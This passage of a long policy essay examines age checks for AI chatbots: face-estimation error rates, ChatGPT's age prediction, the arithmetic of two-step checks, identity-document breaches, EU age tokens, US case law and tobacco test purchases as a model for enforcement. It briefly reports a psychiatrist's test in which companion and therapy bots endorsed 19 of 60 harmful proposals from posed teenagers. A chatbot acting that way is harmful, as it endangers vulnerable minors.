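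The figures in the adult columns look tolerable only because they average over all ages up to 71. With a challenge age of 25, Idemia's program passed 3% of eighteen-year-olds and 10% of twenty-year-olds, so it would send nearly all of the youngest adults to another check. An app popular with students can expect to refer far more than 14% of its adult users.

Error rates also differ between groups. Hanaoka and colleagues found that most programs passed under-age girls as adults more often than under-age boys. Yoti's latest program wrongly passed 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 but 0.8% of boys. Among seventeen-year-olds, Innovatrics' latest program passed 17% of girls born in East Africa and none of the boys born in Eastern Europe. A provider that looks only at the overall error rate could believe its check was working while it wrongly passed a large share of the minors in one group.

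NIST's photographs came from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. Most programs did worse on the border photographs, which officials took by webcam, often with poor contrast or with the traveller's head turned. A photograph a teenager takes with a phone in a dim bedroom is more like those than like a visa photograph. The tests also left out disguises, cosmetics and other attempts to fool the software, so error rates in actual use may be higher. A live service can reduce some of these errors by asking for a second photograph.

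### What the Australian trial found at 13 and 16

Many limits for chatbots and social media are lower than eighteen, and errors are worse at those ages. Australia commissioned a trial before its minimum age for social media took effect. The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases age assurance technology trial findings* reports that the trial assessed more than 60 technologies from 48 suppliers, and concludes that age assurance was effective. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) gives the results for face estimation. Most of the test photographs came from school students and the rest from mystery shoppers.

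With a limit of 13, the programs passed 63% of twelve-year-olds and refused 24% of thirteen-year-olds. With a limit of 16, they passed 73% of fifteen-year-olds and refused 14% of sixteen-year-olds and 9% of seventeen-year-olds. (The text accompanying the table gives the last two rates as 8.5% and 2.6%.) The averages for the limit of 16 leave out two suppliers whose results were consistently poor, so a supplier chosen at random would do worse on average.

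These errors are large because the software had to distinguish people a year apart in age, and its estimates are off by two or three years on average. The Age Check Certification Scheme recommends a buffer, which works like Challenge 25. A service for adults might accept people estimated at 21 or over, refuse those estimated at under 15 and refer everyone in between to a second check. The scheme says wrong acceptances tend to zero for estimates of about 21 or 22. NIST's figures don't support that for the market as a whole, since 15 of the 33 programs in its update passed more than a tenth of seventeen-year-olds even with the cutoff at 25. Several of the 15 were older versions, but a provider may have bought one.

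A buffer also turns away more users who are old enough. For a minimum age of 13, the trial's testers suggested admitting only users the software estimated to be 16 or older. That would keep out most twelve-year-olds, but also most of the thirteen- and fourteen-year-olds the service is supposed to admit. Those eligible children would need a second check, and few could produce a document proving their age.

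John Pane, the chair of the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, resigned from the trial's advisory board in August 2025. The group's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report Released* argued that the evidence contradicted some of the trial's earlier claims. The trial's own tables support that argument for face estimation near the age limit. "Age estimation can be done" is a fair summary of how well the technology tells a ten-year-old from a thirty-year-old, but not a fifteen-year-old from a sixteen-year-old.

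### Age signals from a device or app store

An age signal repeats what the account holder entered or the app store verified earlier, so it is only as accurate as that information. If a parent set up the phone as a child's and entered the right date, the signal is probably more accurate than a face estimate when the child is near the age limit, because it doesn't depend on how old the child looks. If a fifteen-year-old set up her own phone with a false date, every app she opens receives the same false signal. The date of birth she types into an app may match the signal, but the provider shouldn't count the two as independent evidence, because she entered both.

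Second-hand phones and borrowed tablets can make a child look like an adult or an adult look like a child. California's signal hasn't started yet, so nobody can measure how common these errors will be there. Once it does, a regulator could measure them cheaply by asking a sample of families to compare the age range their devices send with their children's real ages.

### How ChatGPT predicts age

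Inference is the only method that uses the chat itself. OpenAI introduced it for ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026. The system bases its prediction on the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use the account and how old it is. The prediction can override the date of birth the user gave at sign-up, and it can change later.

If OpenAI's system classifies an adult account as probably belonging to a minor, the company moves it to a restricted version called ChatGPT for Teens and invites the user to prove their age. The account stays open in the meantime. In August, *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was extending the restricted version to every user under eighteen it could detect.

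"Can detect" is the important qualification. OpenAI says that its prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate in either direction. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in the teen version after the launch, so false rejections do happen, but the article does not establish how often. Complaints will make any such system look as though it errs mainly on the side of caution, because adults who lose features have a reason to complain, while a fifteen-year-old whom the system takes for an adult has a reason to keep quiet.

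OpenAI could measure the missing rates by running its prediction on accounts whose users have since proved their ages with documents, but people whom the system had wrongly flagged would be over-represented. A better test would be to recruit a random sample of users, establish their ages independently and compare those ages with the predictions. Until a provider publishes figures like that, a regulator can't rank age prediction against a face check.

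### How far reading replaces the shopkeeper's sight

A model that infers age from the conversation starts with no information about the user's age and depends on what the user chooses to discuss. If someone only asks for help with spreadsheets, the conversation might never reveal their age.

Software has been better than people at judging age from writing for years. In *How Old Do You Think I Am?* (2013), Dong Nguyen and colleagues found that a program judged the ages of Twitter users better than people who read the same accounts. They also found that people's writing changes most when they are young, which should help in telling children from adults. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could guess personal attributes such as age, income and location from Reddit comments with up to 85% accuracy. Current models are much stronger.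 None of this shows that models can tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, since their lives and vocabulary may be nearly identical.

The larger difficulty is that a clue to age in the conversation may be about someone else. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors. In their first week, 30% of the minors and 1% of the adults ask about Year 10 homework. That makes 30,000 minors and 9,000 adults, who are parents, teachers and older students, so 77% of those who ask are minors. Restricting everyone who asks would wrongly restrict the 9,000 adults and miss the other 70,000 minors.

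More clues about a user's age help, but less than they would if each were independent, because several can have the same cause. A mother who helps her son every evening will mention his homework, his teachers and his exam dates. A system that treated these as separate pieces of evidence would become more and more certain that she was a child. It would do better to look for statements users make about themselves, such as "my mum won't let me".

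A user can also manipulate the information a system uses to judge age. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part E* devotes a chapter to false or manipulated digital footprints. Someone who knows that a chatbot estimates age from conversation may avoid subjects that would reveal their age or pretend to have an adult's life. That is hard to keep up for months with a companion, because the product is meant for confiding in. An occasional user of a general chatbot reveals less.

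So a model can do part of the shopkeeper's job, but later. The shopkeeper could judge a customer's age by a glance at the start of the sale. A model has to judge it from what the user writes, which is weak evidence on the first evening, when the provider has to decide which version to offer, and becomes stronger over the following weeks. Reading is good for catching mistakes made by an earlier check and for deciding whom to ask for proof. A provider that used it alone at sign-up would be relying on the date the user typed.

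### One million users

Error rates that look small can affect a lot of people. Suppose a service with the same million users, of whom 100,000 are minors, admits only adults to some feature. The table compares a balanced check with a stricter one, using illustrative rates that don't come from any particular product.

| | 10% false acceptance, 10% false rejection | 2% false acceptance, 25% false rejection |
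|---|---|---|
| Minors who pass | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Minors stopped | 90,000 | 98,000 |
| Adults stopped | 90,000 | 225,000 |
| Adults as a share of everyone stopped | 50% | About 70% |

The first check classifies nine in ten users correctly, but half the people it stops are adults. Adults outnumber minors nine to one, so wrongly stopping 10% of adults produces as many refusals as correctly stopping 90% of minors. The stricter check stops another 8,000 minors but also another 135,000 adults, or about 17 adults for each extra minor.

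In general, if *p* is again the share of users who are minors, *a* the false acceptance rate and *b* the false rejection rate, adults make up this share of everyone the check stops:

(1 − *p*)*b* / [(1 − *p*)*b* + *p*(1 − *a*)].

If only 1% of users are minors, the balanced check stops 9,000 minors and 99,000 adults, so 92% of those it stops are adults. Even a free check would therefore not be worth using for a product that few minors use.

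A 25% false rejection rate is not pessimistic for a young audience. If 200,000 of the 900,000 adults were aged 18 to 20, split equally among the three ages, Idemia's program at a challenge age of 25 would send about 187,000 of them to another check. Those users alone would make up more than a fifth of all the adults.

### What a second check adds

Shops can tolerate a high rate of false alarms when staff judge age by sight. Under Challenge 25, staff knowingly question many customers who are old enough, and most of those customers show a driving licence and leave with their purchase. Staff use appearance only to decide whom to ask for proof of age, then use the proof to decide whether to sell the cigarettes. The false rejection rate would be very high if they refused sales on appearance alone, but the error rate that matters to the customer is that of both steps combined.

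A chat provider can copy this by offering a document check to everyone the first check stops. Suppose the document check wrongly passes 1% of minors and wrongly stops 10% of adults, including those who have no document or won't show one. The stricter first check sends 98,000 minors and 225,000 adults to the document check. If they all attempt it, 980 more minors get in, for a total of 2,980, and only 22,500 adults are still shut out. With the balanced first check, the two checks together let in 10,900 minors and shut out 9,000 adults.

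The second check therefore helps adults. It can't remove minors who have already passed the first, and it gives the others another chance to get in. If the first check has a false acceptance rate of *a*₁ and a false rejection rate of *b*₁, and the second has rates of *a*₂ and *b*₂, the combined false acceptance rate is *a*₁ + (1 − *a*₁)*a*₂ and the combined false rejection rate is *b*₁*b*₂. A provider should make the first check strict, because minors who pass it never face the second, while adults who fail it can still regain access.

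A provider could instead require every user to pass both checks. The false acceptance rate would then fall to *a*₁*a*₂, or 20 minors out of 100,000 with the stricter first check. But every adult would need a document, and 292,500 of the 900,000 adults would fail one of the checks. That might suit a product that a legislature wanted to keep away from minors even if many adults lost access, but it would be excessive for a general chatbot that can offer a restricted version instead.

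These formulas assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but two checks that both depend on the face will share some errors. A seventeen-year-old who looks 26 is more likely than most to pass a face estimate, and also more likely to resemble an older sister's passport photograph. The clearest case is ChatGPT's second check, because the Persona process may ask for only a live selfie in some countries. If the selfie is used to estimate age, the user is going through age estimation in the terms used here, regardless of the button's label. An eighteen-year-old whom the first system took for a minor may well fail the selfie check too and need a document.

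Another weakness of ChatGPT's arrangement is that OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once the user has verified their age. If a boy gets an adult to pass the check for him, OpenAI loses the chance to catch the mistake through later signs, such as his homework, that age prediction might have picked up. Some adults verify because they don't want OpenAI to guess their age from what they write, and a provider should respect that where the proof is strong. If the only proof is a selfie, it would be safer to keep age prediction running with a high threshold and ask for a document only when there are strong signs that the user is a minor.

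## Limiting what age checks cost adults and teenagers

When an adult bought cigarettes in 1933, the shopkeeper could check his age by looking at him. If ChatGPT's age prediction mistakes an adult for a teenager, he may have to send a selfie or a passport to an outside company, even though the provider it works for already has his email address and a year of his conversations. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Online Technical Assessment Report* (2026) found that the most common age checks require users either to identify themselves by name, email or phone number or to provide an image of their face.

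An identity check can expose more about a chatbot user than about someone buying wine online, because the chatbot's provider may know that he is in debt or thinking of leaving his wife. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, warns that age verification could link every chatbot conversation to a verified identity. Someone who pays for a subscription by card has already given the company his name, so showing a passport takes away less of his privacy than EFF implies. Someone who uses a chatbot without an account to keep her questions private would lose far more. EFF names undocumented people and survivors of abuse among those who avoid services that demand identification.

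### Leaked licences and passports

In October 2025 Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, disclosed that an intruder had accessed data held by its outside customer-service company. The data included images of passports and driving licences from users who had appealed a decision about their age, according to Biometric Update's *Over-retention of age verification data has predictable result in Discord breach*. Security Affairs' *88 ID Verification Breaches Show the Cost of Collecting Identity Data* puts the number of documents at around 70,000. Software had estimated these users' ages from their faces, according to Biometric Update's *Discord partner's manual age verification data breach includes selfies*. An adult whom the software misjudged therefore had to appeal, and the appeal put their identity documents at risk.

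That is a problem for the two-step check recommended in the previous section, because its second step collects the most sensitive records, mainly from adults who were wrongly stopped.

Shop counters are also less safe than they were, because an assistant who scans a licence creates the same kind of record as a website does. On 1 September 2026 KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security journalist's website, reported that a criminal service was selling scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences. Brian Krebs, who runs the site, found his own licence there and those of friends and relatives. The times on the scans matched their travels, and several of them had hired cars on those dates. Another man had handed his licence to a cannabis dispensary that scanned it. The FBI began investigating an apparent breach involving IDScan.net, a verification company. Malwarebytes' *153M+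 driver's licenses for sale on new dark web platform* notes that IDScan.net advertises to dispensaries as a quick way of checking customers' ages. The company said it was looking into the matter, and the source of the scans remains unproven.

Security Affairs describes a report that counted 88 breaches of identity verification systems, 37 of them between January 2024 and August 2026. The list covers more than age checks. It includes Tea, an app for women that asked for selfies and left them in an open storage folder. Without the total number of checks, the count can't be used to calculate the odds that any one person's passport will leak. It is still a reason for a legislature to expect some breaches and limit the data a thief could find.

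### What a deletion rule can do

If a provider receives *n* documents a day and keeps each for *d* days, it holds *nd* documents at any time. A provider that receives 1,000 a day holds 365,000 if it keeps each for a year, or about 42 if it deletes each after an hour.

Deleting documents quickly protects users against an intruder who breaks in once, but much less against one who stays. The sellers of the driving licences boasted that they had been copying new data "continuously" for over a year, and the number of licences on offer grew by nearly 400,000 in a day while Krebs watched. A thief with that kind of access copies each document as it arrives, however soon the company deletes it. Users are better protected if the check runs on their own phones, so that the document never reaches the company.

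A deletion rule also has to cover every copy of the document. A drafter who adopts New York's rule should state explicitly that it covers appeals, emails to a support desk and contractors' copies. The European Commission's *Threat Model*, a security analysis of the EU's age verification app, lists caches, logs and crash reports as other places where an image may survive.

The GUARD Act would require companies to repeat age checks periodically. EFF points out that a company must then either keep the sensitive data or collect it again. Since an adult doesn't become a minor again, the only good reason to recheck is that someone else may be using the account. A law could let the provider store only the word "adult" and require a new check only when the provider sees signs that someone else is using the account.

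### Checks without a government document

Facial age estimation on the user's phone could serve as the more private option that New York requires, as long as the phone shares only the result. An age bracket from the operating system or confirmation from a bank that has already checked the customer's age could also serve.

These options work better for adults than for teenagers. A fourteen-year-old may have no bank account, and the software can't reliably tell her from a twelve-year-old. KGI expects a parent's consent or declaration to be the most practical method for many under-18s, but warns that a check can show that someone is an adult without showing that he is the child's parent. Proving the relationship would require more documents. A law that admits minors with verified parental consent therefore creates an identity record for the parent too, which is another reason to require such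 consent only for products where it matters.

### How an age token works

A token is a digital statement that its holder is over a certain age. The European Union has designed an app to carry these tokens. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2026/1035* (2026) calls for member states to make the app available and for websites to receive only a true-or-false answer by default. France, Denmark, Greece, Italy, Spain, Cyprus and Ireland are piloting the system this year, according to the European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint*.

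The user first installs the app and proves her age to an approved issuer. The European Commission's *Operational, Security, Product, and Architecture Specifications* allow proof such as a national electronic identity, a passport, or the records of a bank or mobile phone company. The issuer then sends her phone a batch of about thirty signed statements, each confirming only that the holder is over eighteen and valid for up to three months.

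When a chatbot provider asks for her age, it sends the app a new random number. The app shows her who is asking, and she approves the request with a PIN, fingerprint or face. The app combines the random number with its answer so nobody can copy the answer and use it elsewhere. The provider checks the issuer's signature against a public EU list. It doesn't contact the issuer, so the issuer never learns that she wanted to use a chatbot.

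The signature on each statement is a unique string of digits, so two websites that received the same statement could compare the digits and recognise her. The app prevents this by using each plain statement once and deleting it. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) explains that single use isn't enough, because an issuer that kept copies could still match them with those a website received, and the issuer knows her name.

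A zero-knowledge proof closes that gap by keeping the signed statement on the phone. The phone uses the statement in a calculation that can succeed only if the signature is valid and the statement gives the holder's age as over eighteen. The provider can verify the result but can't work back to the signature, so the provider and the issuer would have nothing to match even if they pooled their records.

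*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* cautioned that a proof system Google proposed in 2025 was highly complex and that cryptographers had yet to verify it. The EU app uses Longfellow, which came from Google. In its *Threat Model*, the European Commission cites a peer-reviewed paper and three outside reviews, and reports that later releases fixed the problems they found.

### What the token still reveals

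The provider learns that the user is over eighteen. If her phone can't produce a zero-knowledge proof, it sends a plain statement that names the issuer, which usually reveals her country. In April, Biometric Update's *Breaking down the European Commission's white label age verification app* reported that the proofs were ready for Android phones but not for iPhones.

In *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns*, EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objects that the specifications only recommended zero-knowledge proofs. The August 2026 revision made them mandatory, with the plain statement as a fallback that websites must accept. Some of EDRi's other objections still hold. The same organisation may issue the statements and run the app, which makes it easier to observe both the issuing of a statement and its use. The text EDRi criticises also says only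 that issuers needn't keep permanent records, whereas EDRi wants the rules to forbid them from doing so. A statute should adopt EDRi's wording, because records that issuers don't hold can't be stolen from them or handed to a government.

For a chatbot user, the larger limit is that the token hides her identity only during the age check. The provider still has her email address, any payment details, and whatever she says about herself. The token keeps the age limit from reducing her anonymity, roughly as the shopkeeper's glance did.

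Privacy also makes cheating harder to detect. An adult can enrol on a child's phone and leave the child with a batch of proofs that stay valid for three months. The chatbot provider can't tell when one adult's proofs have opened accounts for many children. The European Commission considered scanning the user's face at every check but rejected this as disproportionate, and instead relies on limiting how many batches one person can obtain. That seems the right choice for a chatbot with a restricted version, because a minor who gets through gains some extra features rather than access to a product that is entirely off limits to minors.

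The app now proves only that someone is over eighteen, although its design allows for other ages. EDRi says it also excludes people who lack identity documents or a suitable smartphone, and those who refuse facial recognition. Providers will need another way to check these people's ages, possibly soon, because the proposed EU KIDS Act would extend age checks to AI services and make digital identity wallets the long-term means of verification (Burt, 2026, *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance*).

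### Why American law treats tobacco and speech differently

Nobody has a First Amendment right to buy cigarettes, so a legislature needs only a rational reason to restrict them. If it restricts speech, courts ask how strong the reason is and whether the restriction goes further than it must. Three Supreme Court decisions show how far a state can go to protect minors.

In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a Long Island luncheonette owner who had sold two "girlie" magazines to a sixteen-year-old boy. Adults had a constitutional right to buy the magazines, but the Court held that a state may treat sexual material as obscene for minors even when it isn't obscene for adults, and that the legislature could rationally think it harmful to minors. New York's statute resembled the tobacco rule. It punished the seller, excused an honest mistake about the buyer's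 age if the seller had made a reasonable attempt to check, and left parents free to buy the magazines for their children.

California tried to extend this approach to violent video games, with a penalty of up to $1,000 for selling or renting one to a minor. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck the law down by seven votes to two. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that games are speech and that a state can't add violence to what it may keep from minors just because it thinks violence is bad for them. California had to show a compelling need and a narrow remedy, but its studies found correlations at best, and the law didn't cover equally violent books and cartoons.

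In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, a Texas law requiring websites with a substantial share of sexual material harmful to minors to verify that visitors were adults. The Court held that adults have a right to see such material but no right to avoid proving their age first, and it compared the requirement to showing identification for alcohol or tobacco. Because the Court considered the burden on adults incidental, Texas needed only an important interest and a reasonably tailored law. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, would have asked whether Texas could protect children with less burden on adults' speech.

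A rule against sexual role play with minors has good support in *Ginsberg* and *Paxton*. A ban on friendly conversation looks more like the law struck down in *Brown*, if a chatbot's replies count as speech.

### The courts since *Paxton*

Lower courts have disagreed about age checks for services that aren't pornographic. In the Texas app-store case, Judge Pitman compared the law to one requiring every bookshop to check customers' ages at the door (the opinion is on FindLaw). He acknowledged that suicides had followed chatbot conversations but considered himself bound by the First Amendment and cited *Brown*, according to Fox Rothschild's *Texas Federal Court Enjoins Texas App Store Accountability Act* (2025). The Fifth Circuit has since let Texas enforce the law during the appeal.

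In February 2026, a federal judge in Virginia blocked a law that required social media companies to identify users under sixteen and limit them to an hour a day unless a parent permitted more. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Age Verification Law in Virginia Barred by Court* (2026) reports that she found the law restricted speech based on its content because it exempted news, sports and gaming sites.

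She also found that age checks burden both adults' and minors' access to speech, according to Law360's *Judge* (2026). Chatbot laws that exempt customer service bots or game characters could face the same objection. California's default time limits for chatbots resemble Virginia's one-hour limit.

In June, a judge in Nebraska blocked the state's age verification and parental consent requirements for social media but let it require a dashboard for parents to monitor a minor's account (MediaPost, *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds*, 2026). The same month, the Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio on its law restricting minors' use of social media. In *netchoice*, a collection of posts on the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick and Gellis criticise that decision as a sign that courts are extending *Paxton* beyond pornography. The Supreme Court had already let Mississippi enforce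 age checks and parental consent while litigation continued (Bloomberg Law, *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court*, 2025).

In August 2026, a California judge refused to block SB 976, the addictive-feeds law whose age-check standard California's new chatbot statute borrows. This may be the most useful ruling for chatbot regulators. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the judge's view that a personalised feed is a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not protected speech. A state could similarly argue that a chatbot's memory and late-night notifications are product design, though that argument is harder to make about the sentences the chatbot writes.

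The best-known decision on whether a chatbot's output is speech is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The plaintiff is the mother of a fourteen-year-old Florida boy who died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss most of the case and wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She did let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court will resolve the question in that case. The 2026 rulings above concern social media, feeds and app stores, so defenders of a chatbot law can only argue from them by analogy.

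Free expression protections also limit legislatures outside the United States. France's Constitutional Council struck down a ban on social media for under-fifteens as disproportionate. It also held that the legislature had failed to provide privacy safeguards for the required age checks, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. Leaving those safeguards to later regulations is therefore risky in France.

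### Refusing minors or giving them a restricted version

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under eighteen by 25 November and limit it to two hours a day until then. These users could keep their accounts and use other features, including interactive stories in which they choose between set paths. The company explained that regulators and others had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even when content filters worked perfectly.

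OpenAI still lets teenagers chat with ChatGPT but limits what it will say. Its teen protections reduce graphic violence, sexual and romantic role play, dangerous challenges and content that promotes extreme dieting. Parents who link accounts can set quiet hours or turn off memory, and may receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. Meta took a middle course in January 2026, when it announced a pause in teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version, but let them keep using its general assistant.

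The companies are guarding against different harms. Filters can stop a chatbot from describing a method of self-harm, but they do little for a boy who talks to it for four hours every night because it is easier than talking to his classmates. Each reply he gets may be suitable. Time limits and a ban on encouraging emotional reliance address this kind of use more directly, which is why California's new law includes both.

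A restricted version also reduces the burden of age checks. When a service refuses everyone it takes for a minor, adults stopped by mistake have to identify themselves or leave. With a restricted version, only adults who want the missing features need to prove their age. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet can get it without showing a passport. The burden grows again if the restrictions cover ordinary uses, because more adults will then have a reason to submit documents and more minors will have a reason to cheat.

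### Evidence of harm and benefit

The best experiments have used adults. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 981 adults to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT for four weeks. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so people who were already lonelier may have talked more.

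In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues gave Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, to about half of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders, and put the others on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with that diagnosis, a much larger drop than in the waiting-list group. Clinicians had helped design Therabot and staff monitored its messages, so the trial provides little evidence about commercial companions.

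Studies of young people are mostly surveys and simulations. In 2025, McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that 13% had used generative AI for mental health advice, and that 93% of those users thought it had helped. This is a reason to hesitate before shutting teenagers out, but the survey measured what users thought of the advice, not whether they got better.

Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist, tested the advice that bots give teenagers in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025). Posing as troubled teenagers, he put six harmful proposals to each of ten companion and therapy bots. No bot opposed all six, and together they endorsed 19 of the 60. A shop that failed about a third of its test purchases would be in trouble. The sample was small, the teenagers were fictional, and developers have since released much better models.

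One study is directly relevant to how a restricted version should behave. Pilyoung Kim and colleagues (2025) showed 284 pairs of parents and adolescents two styles of chatbot reply, one that sounded like a friend and one that made clear it came from a machine. Most of the adolescents preferred the friend-like style. Those who did reported more stress and anxiety and poorer relationships with family and peers, which suggests that the style appeals most to the teenagers lawmakers worry about. The study doesn't establish that the style harms them.

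None of these studies assigned minors to use a companion or go without one. The evidence supports limits on particular chatbot behaviour, such as endorsing harmful plans or posing as human, better than it supports banning minors from chatbots altogether. Under *Brown*, an American court might demand stronger evidence for a ban. A regulator that isn't bound by *Brown* could reasonably keep minors off products built around romance or dependence while better studies are under way, since minors have other ways to get help with homework.

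### The case against the GUARD Act

EFF objected to the bill as Senator Hawley introduced it, predicting that teenagers might lose homework help and that small developers couldn't afford the checks. *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights*, published by the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues that verification would end anonymous use and create a national identity database of chatbot users.

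The committee's narrower text addresses part of this criticism, but its definition of a companion is loose enough that EFF's worry about homework help still applies. The warning about a database is overstated, because the bill doesn't require companies to pool their records. But if many providers hire the same verification company, a single breach could expose nearly as much data. The bill's catch-all for "commercially reasonable" methods might allow age tokens. Its supporters could address much of the privacy objection by naming tokens in the bill and requiring providers to accept them.

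*The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions*, from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, focuses on teenagers and parents. ITIF argues that companions can serve minors as tutors, coaches or a place to practise social skills, but gives no data on how often they do. It objects that the bill treats a thirteen-year-old like a sixteen-year-old and does not let parents consent. It would prefer better parental controls and more openness about what companions discuss with children.

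Hawley replies that the bill doesn't ban children from chatbots, only from companions. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a co-sponsor, argued when they introduced it that technology companies had put profit ahead of children's safety too often to be trusted to act on their own. Blumenthal's argument is a fair response to a proposal for voluntary guardrails but a weaker one to ITIF's point about age, because a statute can impose binding duties and still treat thirteen-year-olds differently from sixteen-year-olds.

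The European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors* describes one such compromise, in which members proposed a minimum age of sixteen for AI companions unless a parent authorises use. This would meet ITIF's objection about parents, but it would require verifying the parent too. For a general chatbot, offering a restricted version that requires no identity documents is the less burdensome way to let a fifteen-year-old in.

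## Testing compliance and penalising sellers

A provider that offers minors a restricted version of its chatbot will say that the restrictions work, but an outsider can only check by trying the product. Tobacco law had the same gap for decades, because the 1933 Act made it an offence to sell to a child but didn't require anyone to check whether shops complied.

### Convictions in the 1950s

The offence seldom led to a conviction. Courts in England and Wales convicted 588 people under section 7 in the ten years from 1951 to 1960, according to figures the Home Secretary, R. A. Butler, gave the UK Parliament. The annual number rose unevenly from 24 in 1951 to 90 in 1958, then fell to 54 in 1960.

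These figures can't show how many children bought cigarettes, because Butler gave no count of sales or of shops checked. The rise from 24 to 90 could mean more illegal sales, more active policing or both. But the figures do suggest that an individual shopkeeper ran very little risk of conviction. The Metropolitan Police District had nearly a fifth of the population but only 52 of the convictions, about 9%. That difference is more likely to reflect how the police spent their time than better compliance by London's tobacconists.

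### Powers that Parliament added later

The 1991 Act required every local authority to consider, at least once a year, whether to run an enforcement programme. The *Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026* keeps that duty, but an authority still complies if it considers a programme and decides not to run one. GB News' *Law-flouting vape shops closed at a rate of four a week* reports that trading standards officers in Dorset, who enforce consumer law for the council, made no under-age test purchases of vapes in 2025. Only about 2,500 such officers enforce around 300 laws nationwide, according to the trade magazine Asian Trader.

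Since 2009, magistrates have been able to stop persistent offenders from selling tobacco. Under the 2026 Act, an authority can ask for an order when a court convicts a seller who committed similar offences on at least two other occasions within two years. One kind of order bans sales from the premises for up to a year, whoever runs the shop, so the owner can't avoid it by transferring the business to someone else. The other kind bans the offender from selling anywhere.

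Both orders require a conviction, which a seller avoids by paying a fixed penalty. A shop could pay £100 every time officers caught it and never face a ban, unless the authority chose to prosecute. A chatbot law that uses fixed penalties should count them towards any later ban.

Licensing will add another sanction once ministers make the detailed rules. Anyone selling tobacco or vapes in England will need a personal licence, and the premises will need one too. The fixed penalty for trading without a licence will be £2,500, compared with £200 for selling to a child. An authority will also be able to impose a penalty of up to £2,500, without going to court, for breach of a licence condition.

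The most useful part of a licensing scheme for a chatbot regulator would be the list of businesses to test. American courts are especially hostile to laws that require permission before speech, so a duty to register would be legally safer in the United States than a licence. The 2026 Act also makes directors and managers liable if they agreed to an offence or caused it through neglect. That rule would be worth copying for companion apps run by tiny companies with few assets.

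### How a test purchase works

Officers choose shops at random or because of complaints. They recruit a volunteer below the age limit, get a parent's consent and photograph the volunteer on the day so that a court can see how old she looked. She asks for the product while an officer waits nearby. In the usual British practice, she tells the truth if the shop assistant asks her age. If the assistant sells to her, she hands the product to the officer, who records the evidence and tells the seller. The authority then chooses between advice, a warning, a fixed penalty and prosecution.

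*Wm Morrisons Supermarkets Plc v Reading Borough Council* (2012), a High Court case, concerned a test of this kind. On 19 September 2009 a fifteen-year-old boy working for the council asked for ten Benson & Hedges cigarettes at a Morrisons kiosk. The assistant apparently didn't understand, so the boy asked again. The assistant then consulted a colleague and sold them to him. Magistrates fined the company £2,000 and ordered it to pay £6,648 in costs.

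Morrisons appealed, arguing that the boy had acted as the council's agent, so the shop had sold the cigarettes to the council and not to a child. Mr Justice Lloyd Jones accepted that the boy probably was an agent but held that section 7 applies whenever a minor enters into the sale, whoever ends up owning the goods. The section covers purchases "whether for his own use or not", and a child who buys for somebody else will often be that person's agent. It also exempts messenger boys in uniform, which would have been largely unnecessary if the offence did not cover sales to agents.

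Lord Justice Hooper agreed, adding that if Morrisons were right, a shop could defeat the law with a sign telling buyers under eighteen that ownership would not pass to them. His argument is also a good answer to a chatbot provider that relies on the minimum age in its terms of service.

The judgment gives no guidance on due diligence. The magistrates had found that Morrisons did not take enough care, and the only question before the High Court was whether the test purchase was a sale.

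A chatbot provider would have a stronger version of Morrisons' argument. The tester might be an adult researcher or a program posing as a fourteen-year-old, in which case no minor has received anything. A statute should therefore make such a test evidence of how the provider treats minors, and bar providers from using their terms of service to exclude testers.

### How often shops fail

American states have a financial reason to test shops. Under a federal rule known as the Synar amendment, a state can lose up to 10% of a grant for preventing and treating substance abuse if more than 20% of its shops sell to under-age testers. North Dakota Health and Human Services (2025) put that state's grant at about $7 million a year, so the state could lose up to about $700,000.

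The table also includes Scottish results from *Illegal sales of tobacco and vapes to under 18s in Scotland* (Chartered Trading Standards Institute, 2025) and English results from a government-funded campaign, as reported by the trade magazine Convenience Store. The other American figures come from *Attorney General Mayes Announces 451 Criminal Citations in Crackdown on Tobacco Sales* (Arizona Attorney General's Office) and, for Indiana, *Tobacco product sales to underage Hoosiers hit 12-year low in 2025* (Prevention Insights, 2026).

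| Place and period | Product | Attempts | Share that ended in a sale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
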